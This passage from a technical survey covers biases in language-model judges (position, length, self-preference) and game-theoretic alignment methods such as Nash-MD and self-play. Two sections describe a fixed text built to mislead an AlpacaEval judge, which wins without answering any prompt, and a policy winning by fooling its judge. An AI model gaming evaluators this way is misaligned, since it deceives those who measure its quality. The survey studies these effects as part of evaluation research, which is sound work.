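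The low figures are partly due to how two of the papers handle verdicts that flip when the order is swapped. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, treat such a verdict as a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) looks for cycles only among verdicts that stay the same after the swap. Both choices remove many of the close pairs, where most cycles arise. The long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) may also be harder to compare. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that such inconsistency is common and worse in weaker judges.

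Brocai and Becker argue that a judge's inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking, because an error on two nearly equal texts hardly changes their scores. Across their judges and datasets, how well a judge reproduced the human ranking correlated only weakly with its consistency on close pairs (0.25), but strongly with its consistency on pairs that people rated far apart (0.90). This is reassuring for ranking very unequal models, but less so for comparing two leading ones, where most pairs may be close.

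### Position and length

Judges often favor a response because of its position. The five judges that Han and Kim tested, all in use in 2026, gave the same result in both orders on 78.5 to 89.4% of comparisons. Gemma 3 4B, the weakest judge in Brocai and Becker's study, did so on only 22% of the school texts.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. When GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict with the order, it favored the text shown first 97% of the time on the school texts and 3% of the time on the student essays. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* finds that the layout of the judge's prompt determines the direction, and that no single layout works best for every judge. A developer therefore can't remove the bias by subtracting a fixed amount, and has to run the judge on each pair in both orders.

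Swapping the order of the responses keeps position bias from favoring either model, but it pulls the win rate toward one half. Suppose a judge's verdict flips on 78% of the pairs, each counted as half a win, and favors model A on 80% of the rest. A then scores 0.78 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.8 = 0.566. Most of the reduction in A's lead comes from pairs that the judge could not decide, though people might have had a clear preference on them.

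Swapping positions doesn't correct a judge's bias toward long responses, because the judge will favor them in either position. AlpacaEval's correction uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long. In the study by Xu and colleagues, this improved agreement with the human ranking much more than the round robin did. With a fixed opponent, it raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.814 to 0.950 and cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from 35 to 17. But a length-controlled win rate no longer estimates policy preference, because the models' responses differ in length. If people prefer some longer answers because they contain more, the correction can remove part of a real advantage.

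### Judges that favor related models

A judge may favor a model trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

To measure the bias, they compare the win rate that a judge gives its own student with the average of that win rate and the one the other judge gives the same student. If a student wins 62% of the time with its teacher as judge and 38% with the other, the average is 50% and the score is 12/50, or 24%. The score is thus a relative difference, and not a number of percentage points. The results for students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT and Gemini models as teachers or judges, depend on how closely judge and teacher are related:

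| Relation between judge and teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two teachers and judges, so the bias isn't universal. Style seems to be part of the cause, because the score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Li and colleagues rewrote the responses to remove their style. The judges could not reliably recognize their students' responses, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest is unlikely to help.

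Such results make some published gains hard to interpret. Tsai and colleagues raised a Llama model's length-controlled win rate over GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge, and they cite preference leakage as a reason for caution.

Apparent favoritism isn't always bias, however, because a judge may pick its own answer when that answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add that a judge comparing answers to a question it can't solve may choose badly no matter who wrote them. Han and Kim found that, compared with human voters, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored models from their own company, but Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Anthropic's models down and GPT-6 Luna strongly favored Anthropic's models.

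### More verdicts don't correct a biased judge

Using more prompts reduces sampling error but not the difference between the judge's preferences and people's. In an extreme case, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted one fixed text, crafted to mislead the judge, as the response to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. It scored 86.5% with length control and 76.9% without. The standard error of the lower figure is only about 1.5 points, so a reader could not have told from the statistics that the text answered none of the questions.

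Han and Kim measured the problem under ordinary conditions. Their five judges each compared 4,000 pairs of responses from nine models, using pairs that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena. The Kendall correlation between a judge's ranking of the models and the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The human votes had a clear winner for 23 pairs of models. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of these, and 25 verdicts per pair were enough to get this result. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear result on 14 pairs and agreed with the voters on only seven. It did not reliably reproduce the human result on 16 of the 23 pairs, even with the largest samples tested, of up to 100 verdicts. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may be why it did badly.

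Haiku and Flash-Lite were both wrong about the same pair of models, so agreement between judges does not show that they are right. Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human judgments to find out which judge suits the task.

Even a judge that always picks the response most people prefer can give the wrong policy preference, because it counts a narrow majority as a full win. Suppose that 55% of people prefer A's response on 60% of prompts, and 90% prefer B's on the other 40%. People's expected preference for A over B is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37, which favors B, but the judge gives A a win rate of 0.6.

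Real judges come close to this certainty. When Han and Kim ran each of 500 comparisons three times, Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times in every case, and Haiku did so in 94% of them. They also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 pairs of responses. When all twelve picked the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges may still have picked the response that most people prefer. If about 60% of people prefer a response, a judge that always picks it will agree with a random voter about 60% of the time, but its verdicts will count as a 100% win where the response preference is only 0.6.

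Xu and colleagues avoid some of this by using the probability that the judge assigns to each answer instead of its final verdict. That probability reflects the judge's uncertainty, which may be quite different from how much people disagree. To estimate the response preference of a population, a developer needs votes from many people, or a judge tested on how well it predicts how their votes split.

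## Why game-theoretic alignment takes policy preference as its objective

A policy's win rate depends on its opponent. A developer could choose one opponent in advance and look for the policy that beats it most often, but that policy may lose to a third one. This happened to the summarization model that Munos and colleagues trained only to beat its starting model.

This can happen even if people's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, and people prefer a to b with probability 0.55, a to c with probability 0.6, and b to c with probability 0.9. Response a beats both others. But if the opponent always answers c, the best policy against it always answers b, because b scores 0.9 and a scores only 0.6. That policy loses to one that always answers a.

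Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the developer can choose any policy, one policy is best against all opponents at once, as Zhang and Ranganath prove. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, the best policy can depend on the opponent. Cai, Zhao and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) that training against a fixed opponent therefore gives no guarantee against stronger policies. Replacing the opponent with the latest winner may not help either. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always switches to the move that beats the last one goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

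### The max-min objective

Munos and colleagues instead look for the policy with the best result against its worst opponent:

maximize over π: minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π').

The minimum is the policy's score against whichever opponent does best against it. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has a minimum of 0, and an equal mixture of all three moves has a minimum of 0.5.

In any such game, no policy's minimum score across opponents can exceed 0.5, because the opponent can always copy the policy, and a policy scores exactly 0.5 against itself. The best a developer can hope for is therefore a policy that scores at least 0.5 against every opponent, though it may tie with many of them.

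### Why an unbeaten policy exists

The proof uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. The theorem applies here because policy preference is linear in each policy and both players can mix their policies. It also requires a finite set of responses, which Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, obtain by capping the length of a response. The theorem then gives

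max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π') = min over π' of max over π of P(π ≻ π').

On the left side of the equation, the opponent chooses after seeing π, while on the right the opponent chooses first. The two sides are equal, so choosing second brings no advantage.

Now suppose that no policy is unbeaten.

1. Every policy then has a minimum below one half, so the left side is below one half.
2. By the theorem, the right side is also below one half. So there is a single opponent, π', against which every policy scores less than one half.
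3. "Every policy" includes π' itself. But π' scores exactly one half against itself, which is a contradiction.

So at least one unbeaten policy exists, and the value of the game is one half. If both players use an unbeaten policy, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. An unbeaten policy is therefore also called an equilibrium policy.

The proof shows that such a policy exists but not how to find it. For a short list of responses, a standard method called linear programming finds it quickly. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per response, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses, so developers have to approximate the policy by training.

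### An example with three responses

Munos and colleagues work out the equilibrium for a prompt with three responses and three types of people. Each type has a preference about only one pair of responses:

| Type | Share of people | Share if ε = 0.1 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/3 − ε | 23.3% | y₂ over y₁ |
| **2** | 1/3 + ε/2 | 38.3% | y₁ over y₃ |
| **3** | 1/3 + ε/2 | 38.3% | y₃ over y₂ |

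People who are indifferent between two responses pick each half the time. With ε = 0.1, everyone of type 1 picks y₂ over y₁, and so do half of the rest, so

P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 0.233 + 0.767 × 0.5 = 0.617.

In the same way, P(y₁ ≻ y₃) and P(y₃ ≻ y₂) are both 0.692. The preferences form a cycle. P(y₂ ≻ y₁) exceeds one half by 0.117, and the other two probabilities exceed it by 0.192 each.

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities with which the equilibrium policy gives the three responses. It scores at least one half against each response. If we average those scores, weighted by p₁, p₂ and p₃, we get its score against itself, which is exactly one half. So its score against every response that it gives must be exactly one half too. If it gives all three, its gains and losses against each response must cancel:

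- against y₁: p₂ × 0.117 = p₃ × 0.192,
- against y₂: p₃ × 0.192 = p₁ × 0.117,
- against y₃: p₁ × 0.192 = p₂ × 0.192.

These equations hold when each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For y₁, y₂ and y₃, those margins are 0.192, 0.192 and 0.117. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.383, 0.383 and 0.233.

These probabilities don't measure how popular each response is. Response y₃ has a higher average win rate than y₂ against the three responses (0.5 versus 0.475), but the equilibrium policy gives it less often. Munos and colleagues consider the nearly even mixture a better match for the diversity of preferences than a single response. The mixture still doesn't represent people proportionally, since 38.3% of them prefer y₃ in the one pair they care about, and the policy gives it only 23.3% of the time.

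### How the reward optimum differs

Suppose a developer fits Bradley-Terry rewards to the same population, with data that compare all three responses equally often. With ε = 0.1, the rewards are about 0.1 for y₁, 0 for y₃ and −0.1 for y₂. Without a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward always answers y₁, and it loses to y₂ 61.7% of the time. If ε is −0.1, the order of the rewards reverses and the policy always answers y₂.

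The change happens abruptly at ε = 0. If the share of type 1 rises from 33.2% to 33.4%, the reward optimum switches from always y₁ to always y₂, while none of the three probabilities in the equilibrium policy changes by more than 0.2 percentage points. A developer who estimates the shares from a sample could easily misjudge them by more than 0.2 points.

A KL penalty makes the switch gradual as ε passes through zero. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equally often, the policy trained on reward at ε = 0.1 gives y₁ 67% of the time, y₃ 24% and y₂ 9%. This policy still loses to one that always gives y₂, which scores 0.53 against it.

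Maura-Rivero and colleagues produced the same contrast with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They simulated a population with three equally common rankings of red, green and blue that together form a cycle, and drew 2,048 comparisons from it. A copy trained by RLHF named green every time, while a copy trained with the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues named each color about a third of the time. Nothing in the population favored green, so the RLHF result came from chance in sampling or training. The experiment used only one prompt and three one-word answers, and it doesn't show how often real preferences produce this problem.

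### Each prompt is a separate game

The three-response example has one prompt, but a policy has to respond to many. If the developer can choose any policy, the response probabilities for one prompt don't constrain those for another, so the developer can solve the game for each prompt separately and combine the solutions into one policy. That policy scores at least one half on every prompt, so it scores at least one half on average, however the prompts are weighted.

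Conversely, a policy that is unbeaten overall is also unbeaten on every prompt, provided every prompt has some chance of being drawn. Suppose a policy is unbeaten on 99% of the draws, but on the remaining 1% some response scores 0.6 against it. An opponent can copy the policy on the 99% and give the better response on the 1%, which beats the policy overall with a score of 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.501. When two finished models are compared, a large win on one prompt can make up for losses on others, but a policy that solves the max-min problem can't lose on any prompt.

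### When the choice of policies is limited

A real language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on one prompt can change its responses to another. In an extreme case, a model can't tell two prompts apart and has to respond to both with the same probabilities. Suppose that on prompt 1, 80% of people prefer a to b, and on prompt 2, 90% prefer b to a. An unrestricted policy would answer a to the first and b to the second. If prompt 1 has weight w, the restricted model faces an average preference for a over b of

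0.8w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.7w.

This is above one half when w is more than 4/7, or about 0.57, and the unbeaten policy then always answers a. For smaller w, it always answers b. The prompt weights now determine the result, although they made no difference to the unrestricted policy.

An unbeaten policy still exists in this example because any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. Without that property, there may be none. If the developer can choose only one of the three dice policies from earlier, for example, another will score 5/9 against it. The margins are all equal, so by the rule from the three-response example the equilibrium is an equal mixture. Against π₁, for instance, it scores

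(1/2 + 4/9 + 5/9) / 3 = 1/2.

Dudík and colleagues use this kind of mixing to guarantee a solution for any finite set of policies. A developer can implement the mixture by keeping all three models and picking one at random for each prompt. This is awkward for large language models because it means running several of them at once, as *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) points out. A single network could learn to imitate the mixture if it is flexible enough, but the existence proof doesn't guarantee this.

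A policy is also unbeaten only relative to the policies considered. The equal mixture of the dice policies gives each number from 1 to 9 equally often, and it scores 0.056 against a policy that always answers 9. *COMAL* considers only policies whose responses the starting model could also give. Mixtures of such policies satisfy the same restriction, so an unbeaten policy exists among them, but a response that the starting model could not give could still beat it.

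### Earlier versions of the same idea

Voting theorists described this solution long before anyone applied it to language models. According to Halpern and colleagues, Germain Kreweras introduced it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically in 1984. In an election where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, every candidate would lose to another in a head-to-head vote. Kreweras's solution is to draw the winner from a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the candidates.

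The margin of one candidate over another is the share of voters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. When the candidates are responses to a single prompt, the margin is 2P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1, so an average margin of at least zero is the same as an expected preference of at least one half. An unbeaten policy is therefore a maximal lottery for that prompt.

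Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this equivalence for the objective of Munos and colleagues, with ties counting one half. Their proof also covers data in which people must pick a response even when indifferent, as long as they then choose at random.

Dudík and colleagues later rediscovered the same concept and called it the von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues call it the minimax winner, and trace it through Kreweras and Fishburn as well as work on voting by Simpson in 1969 and Kramer in 1973. They define it as a pair of distributions, one for each player, and prove that there is always a solution in which both players use the same distribution, so a developer needs to train only one model.

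The solution can leave some responses out. If one response beats every other, the only maximal lottery gives that response every time. Swamy and colleagues describe a case with four options, three of which form a cycle. The minimax winner chooses each of the three a third of the time and never chooses the fourth.

More than one maximal lottery can exist when some preferences are exactly tied. For example, if two responses tie with each other and beat all the rest, any mixture of the two is a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues call these cases degenerate because a small change in the preferences usually leaves only one maximal lottery. But language models may come close to such ties fairly often, because many of their responses differ only in wording and people may like them equally well.

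### Adding a KL penalty

In practice, most game-theoretic methods add the KL penalty used in RLHF. Munos and colleagues define the regularized preference as

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π' ‖ μ).

The regularized game subtracts a penalty from each player's score, proportional to the KL divergence of its policy from the reference policy μ, and adds the same amount to the other player's score. The two players' scores therefore still sum to one, and a policy still scores one half against itself. The KL divergence is an average over prompts, so the regularized game also splits into one game per prompt.

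*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for the penalty. A preference model trained on the reference policy's responses is accurate mainly for similar responses. The people who label the data make mistakes and may not represent the population. The penalty also keeps the policy random, as long as the reference policy is random.

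Another benefit is that the equilibrium becomes unique. To see why, suppose there were two different equilibrium policies, π and π̃.

1. Neither can beat the other, so P_τ(π ≻ π̃) = 1/2.
2. Let m be an equal mixture of the two. The preference part of m's score against π̃ is the average of the preference parts for π and π̃, because policy preference is linear.
3. The penalty for m is smaller than the average of the penalties for π and π̃, because KL divergence is strictly convex, which means that mixing two different policies always gives less than their average divergence.
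4. So m scores more than one half against π̃, which contradicts the assumption that π̃ is an equilibrium policy.

As in RLHF, the best policy against a fixed opponent multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential factor. At the equilibrium, the policy is the best response to itself, so it satisfies

π(y | x) = μ(y | x) · e^(P(y ≻ π | x)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike the RLHF formula, this one has π on both sides, so it doesn't give the answer directly.

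### The regularized equilibrium can lose

The equilibrium policy of the regularized game is guaranteed to be unbeaten only when the score includes the penalties. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) states this guarantee as a regularized score of at least one half against any policy. Liu and colleagues emphasize in *COMAL* that the guarantee doesn't carry over to the ordinary win rate.

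Suppose people prefer a to b with probability 0.8, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Whatever mixture the opponent uses, a scores 0.3 more than b, so the equilibrium odds of a to b are e^(0.3/τ). The table compares the resulting policy with one that always answers a:

| τ | How often the equilibrium policy answers a | Its score against "always a" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 0.372 |
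| 0.3 | 73% | 0.419 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.486 |

A stronger penalty makes the loss larger. According to *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), stronger regularization speeds up training but moves the solution further from the equilibrium of the original game. Both that paper and *COMAL* avoid this trade-off by repeatedly replacing the reference policy during training.

We can find out which opponents might win by rearranging the guarantee. If π is the regularized equilibrium policy, then for any opponent π',

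P(π ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − τ · [KL(π' ‖ μ) − KL(π ‖ μ)].

So an opponent that stays at least as close to the reference policy as π does can't beat π. An opponent that moves further away can, but by at most τ times the additional divergence. In the example, where τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy scores 0.486 against "always a", just above the lower bound of 0.481.

### Exploitability

Training only approximates an equilibrium, so developers need a measure of how close a policy is. The exploitability of π is how far above one half the best opponent can score against it:

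exploitability of π = maximum over π' of P(π' ≻ π) − 1/2.

It is zero if π is unbeaten and positive otherwise. In the three-response example with ε = 0.1, it takes these values:

| Policy | Best opponent | Opponent's score | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always y₁** | Always y₂ | 0.617 | 0.117 |
| **Always y₂** | Always y₃ | 0.692 | 0.192 |
| **Always y₃** | Always y₁ | 0.692 | 0.192 |
| **A third of each** | Always y₁ | 0.525 | 0.025 |
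| **Equilibrium** | Any | 0.5 | 0 |

Many papers report the duality gap instead. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) defines it for one prompt as the highest score any opponent can get against π minus the lowest score π can get against any opponent. By the complement rule, those two scores add up to 1, so the gap is twice the exploitability. For example, the policy that always answers y₁ has a duality gap of 0.233. Papers that use the regularized game define the gap with P_τ, so a gap of zero under that definition doesn't mean that the policy is unbeaten in ordinary comparisons.

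If opponents can use any policy, the overall exploitability is the average exploitability on each prompt, weighted by ρ. The weights don't affect which policies are exactly unbeaten, but they do affect how much a remaining weakness adds to the total. For example, an exploitability of 0.1 on one prompt in a thousand adds only 0.0001.

Exploitability is much harder to measure for a real language model, because no one can try every opponent. Any opponent that beats the model gives a lower bound on its exploitability. In the table of fourteen summarization models, the win rates imply an exploitability of at least about 0.35 for the model trained only to beat the starting model, and at least about 0.10 for the RLHF model. The table gives no positive bound for the Nash-MD model that beat all the others, but its exploitability could still be large, because Munos and colleagues didn't train any of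 the others to beat it.

Errors in the preference model also limit what a low exploitability means. If the model is off by at most 0.05 for every pair of responses, a policy that is unbeaten according to the model can still have a true exploitability of up to 0.05. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* identifies two obstacles that no method of selecting from a reference policy's responses can overcome: a preference model with large errors, and a reference policy that rarely gives the responses needed for the equilibrium.

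### Whether alignment is a contest

Zhang and Ranganath object that "aligning to preferences is not inherently a constant sum endeavor". People who use a language model want good responses, and they can get them without anyone losing. The game is constant-sum because of the choice of h, the function applied to each response preference, and Zhang and Ranganath see no obvious reason to consider only the identity function. Ye and colleagues write that they used the preference probability mostly for historical reasons, and that log-odds would also have worked.

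The choice makes some difference. These are the equilibrium policies for the three-response example when both players maximize the average of h:

| Function h | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Constant sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.233 | Yes |
| **Log-odds** | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.227 | Yes |
| **Logarithm** | 0.355 | 0.416 | 0.229 | No |

All three are similar here, but only the identity gives a policy that is unbeaten in the ordinary sense. Always answering y₃ scores 0.512 against the policy from the logarithm. More generally, an equilibrium of a game without a constant sum guarantees only that neither player can gain by changing policy alone. It doesn't guarantee either player a minimum score against other opponents, which was the reason for using the max-min objective.

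One can also describe the objective without a contest. Cai and colleagues define an aligned policy as one that no other policy dominates in pairwise comparisons. On this view, the opponent is a way to check the policy against every alternative, and no actual competitor needs to exist. This answers the complaint about the word "game", but it doesn't show that a developer should want an unbeaten policy.

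### Whether the worst-case opponent matters to users

A user normally sees one response and never the opponent's, so it may seem odd to judge a policy by the opponent that does best against it, especially if no one would release that opponent.

One reply is that the opponent stands for another model the developer could have released instead. If π' beats π 60% of the time, people would usually have preferred the responses from π', which is a reason to release π' whether or not anyone else has released it. If a policy is unbeaten, no alternative is preferred to it more often than not. The argument is strong when each prompt has one response that beats all the others, because the max-min policy then gives that response.

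The argument is weaker when preferences form a cycle. In the three-response example, the equilibrium policy scores exactly one half against "always y₁", so people don't prefer it on average. Its only advantage is that "always y₂" beats "always y₁" but not the equilibrium policy. If the developer knows that the real alternative is "always y₁", the equilibrium policy is too cautious, since "always y₂" would score 0.617. A company whose competitors can respond has more reason for caution, because "always y₂" would lose to "always y₃". For a developer without competitors, the equilibrium policy needs another justification, such as the welfare guarantee that Halpern and colleagues describe, which concerns how the policy treats people who disagree.

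A more practical problem arises if the judge is a model, because the worst-case opponent may win by misleading it. For example, one fixed text scored over 76% on AlpacaEval without answering any of the questions. If such a text beat every real answer, the max-min policy for that judge would always write it.

The KL penalty reduces this risk for both players. In the formula for the regularized equilibrium, the exponential factor is at most e^(1/τ) and Z(x) is at least 1, so no response can become more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the misleading text has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under that policy, which is realistic for 100 unusual tokens, its probability can't rise above about 10⁻⁵⁷ at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.001, the factor can be as large as 10⁴³⁴, so the penalty no longer prevents the policy from writing the text every time.

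## How training methods optimize policy preference

Every prompt has an equilibrium policy, but a language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute it directly. Developers instead start from a policy that can already answer prompts and improve it step by step against an opponent.

### From a comparison to a training signal

For a given opponent π', policy preference is the average of P(y ≻ π' | x), the win rate of each response y against that opponent, over the policy's responses. A developer can use this win rate as the response's reward and maximize it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike a reward model's score, this reward changes with the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, paper has a reward of 0.625 if the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. If the opponent plays scissors half the time instead, paper's reward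 falls to 0.375.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, in the direction that raises policy preference fastest. With the opponent held fixed, only the probabilities π_θ(y | x) depend on θ. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

gradient of P(π_θ ≻ π') = average of [ ∇ log π_θ(y | x) × P(y ≻ π' | x) ],

where the average is over prompts from ρ and responses from π_θ. The developer doesn't need to know the win rate exactly. One response y' from the opponent and one judgment between y and y' give an estimate that is correct on average.

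Munos and colleagues subtract one half from the preference, which leaves the average gradient unchanged because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1. With a judge that only says which response is better, a win then makes the response more likely and a loss makes it less likely by the same amount. Adding the KL penalty gives their full training signal:

∇ log π_θ(y | x) × [ P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ · log( π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x) ) ].

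In self-play, the opponent is the current policy, but the developer must still treat it as fixed when differentiating. Every policy has an expected preference of exactly one half against itself, so differentiating through both copies would give a gradient of zero.

### One update by hand

The theory mostly concerns an idealized update that changes each response's probability directly. From the current policy π_t, it moves to the policy that maximizes

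η · P(π ≻ π') − KL(π ‖ π_t),

where the step size η controls how far the policy moves. This is the RLHF problem with π_t as the reference policy and the win rate as the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

π_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) · e^(η · P(y ≻ π' | x)) / Z(x).

This is the exponential-weights update. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and updates against its own current policy with η = 2:

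| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current probability** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Win rate against the current policy** | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| **Multiplier, e^(2 × win rate)** | 2.718 | 3.490 | 2.117 |
| **Product** | 1.359 | 0.873 | 0.529 |
| **New probability (product / 2.761)** | 0.492 | 0.316 | 0.192 |

The new policy plays paper more often and beats the old one with probability 0.516. In self-play, an exact update always gives a policy that beats the old one with probability at least one half, because keeping the old policy would score one half with no penalty.

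### The choice of opponent

If the opponent is a fixed model, training approaches the best response to that model, which may lose to others.

In self-play, the opponent improves along with the policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that, because the game is symmetric, two players that start with the same policy and use the same update rule stay identical, so a second player is redundant. Training only one saves memory and avoids the instability of training two networks against each other.

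The opponent can also be a mixture of all past policies. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each new policy is the best response to an equal mixture of the earlier ones. That mixture converges to the equilibrium, but the developer has to store and run every earlier model. Munos and colleagues also tried averaging the parameters of past models instead of their response probabilities, which takes less storage and computation.

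Nash-MD, the main method in "Nash Learning from Human Feedback", trains the current policy against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy. If the current policy is 9 times as likely to produce one response as another, and the reference policy is equally likely to produce either, a weight of 0.2 on the reference policy reduces the odds in the mixture to 9^0.8, or about 5.8 to 1. In the paper's summarization experiment, weights from 0.125 to 0.375 worked better than self-play (weight 0) or training against the reference policy alone (weight 1).

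### Why self-play can circle

Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player keeps making the same self-play update:

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's score | Score against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| 14 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

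The policy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new policy beats the one before it, but after 14 improvements the latest policy only ties the starting one and is much easier to exploit. The equilibrium, an equal mixture of the three moves, ties every opponent, so the rewards never move the policy toward it. Smaller steps slow the policy's spiral away from the equilibrium but don't reverse it.

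The average behaves much better. The 14 policies before the last one average 0.33 rock, 0.29 paper and 0.38 scissors, and the best opponent scores only 0.545 against that mixture. The general argument is short:

1. With suitable step sizes, exponential weights is a "no-regret" method. Over many rounds, its average reward falls short of what the best single response would have earned by an amount that shrinks to zero.
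2. In self-play, the policy's average reward is exactly one half, so no single response can have averaged much more than one half.
3. By linearity, a response's average win rate against the successive policies is its win rate against their equal mixture. So no response beats the mixture by much.

If the policy starts by giving all N possible responses equal probability and the step size is well chosen, the standard bound on the mixture's exploitability after T updates is √(log N / (2T)). For three responses and 100 updates, the bound is 0.074.

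This is convergence on average, meaning that the mixture of all the policies approaches the equilibrium while the current policy may keep circling. In last-iterate convergence, the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium, so the developer can deploy the final model and discard the rest.

Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with SPO, their self-play method. The judge preferred positions far from the center, but each position lost to those in a 45-degree slice ahead of it. During training, the robot's final position in each run kept moving around a circle. Only the average over training matched the equilibrium they expected, an even spread around the circle.

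### How Nash-MD makes the last policy converge

Nash-MD first computes the geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, with weight ητ on the reference. It then makes an exponential-weights update from that mixture, which it also uses as the opponent. Each update therefore pulls the policy toward the reference, which counteracts the outward spiral.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, with the same start and step size, τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the policy's probabilities after 14 updates are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. The best opponent scores 0.54 against it, compared with 0.90 under plain self-play. The example favors the method because the reference policy is already the equilibrium.

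Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy converges in general, though to the equilibrium of the regularized game, which can still lose ordinary comparisons. If π* is that equilibrium, each update satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

An update thus removes at least a fraction ητ of the remaining divergence but may add an error of up to 2η². With a constant step size the guarantee stalls at 2η/τ, so they shrink the step over time, with η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) at update t. After T updates this gives

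KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

This bound is O(1/T), so doubling the number of updates halves it. It also depends heavily on the penalty. Guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 800 updates at τ = 1 and about 80,000 at τ = 0.1. The theorem assumes that every update is exact, but a neural network only approximates the update from samples.

### Estimating or avoiding the win rate

The exact update needs P(y ≻ π_t | x), an average over all responses the current policy could generate. SPO estimates it by comparing a sample with other samples. In robot control, where there is no prompt, Swamy and colleagues keep a queue of 10 to 100 recent samples and reward each new sample by the fraction of the queue it beats. Language model training can't use such a queue because responses to different prompts aren't comparable. It requires several responses to each prompt, and even eight responses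 give 28 pairs to compare.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) turns each update into a regression problem. It collects a large batch of responses, then trains the new policy so that the change in its log-probabilities matches the differences in win rate. For two responses with win rates of 0.65 and 0.35, the training target is σ(0.65 − 0.35) ≈ 0.57. In theory, DNO still needs those win rates.

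The practical version of DNO replaces them with ratings. GPT-4 scores several of the model's responses along with one of its own, and training keeps only pairs whose scores are far apart. Training then uses the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference. This loss treats the higher-scoring response as certain to win. Rosset and colleagues justify this by rescaling the rewards, since multiplying them by 10 raises the target in the example from 0.57 to 0.95. Their 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7% to 33%.

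Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid the win rate altogether. Their method, INPO, aims for almost the same update as Nash-MD, except that the opponent is the current policy instead of the mixture. The update fixes how much the log-odds between any two responses should change, after allowing for the pull toward the reference policy. If h is this adjusted change, the correct value is

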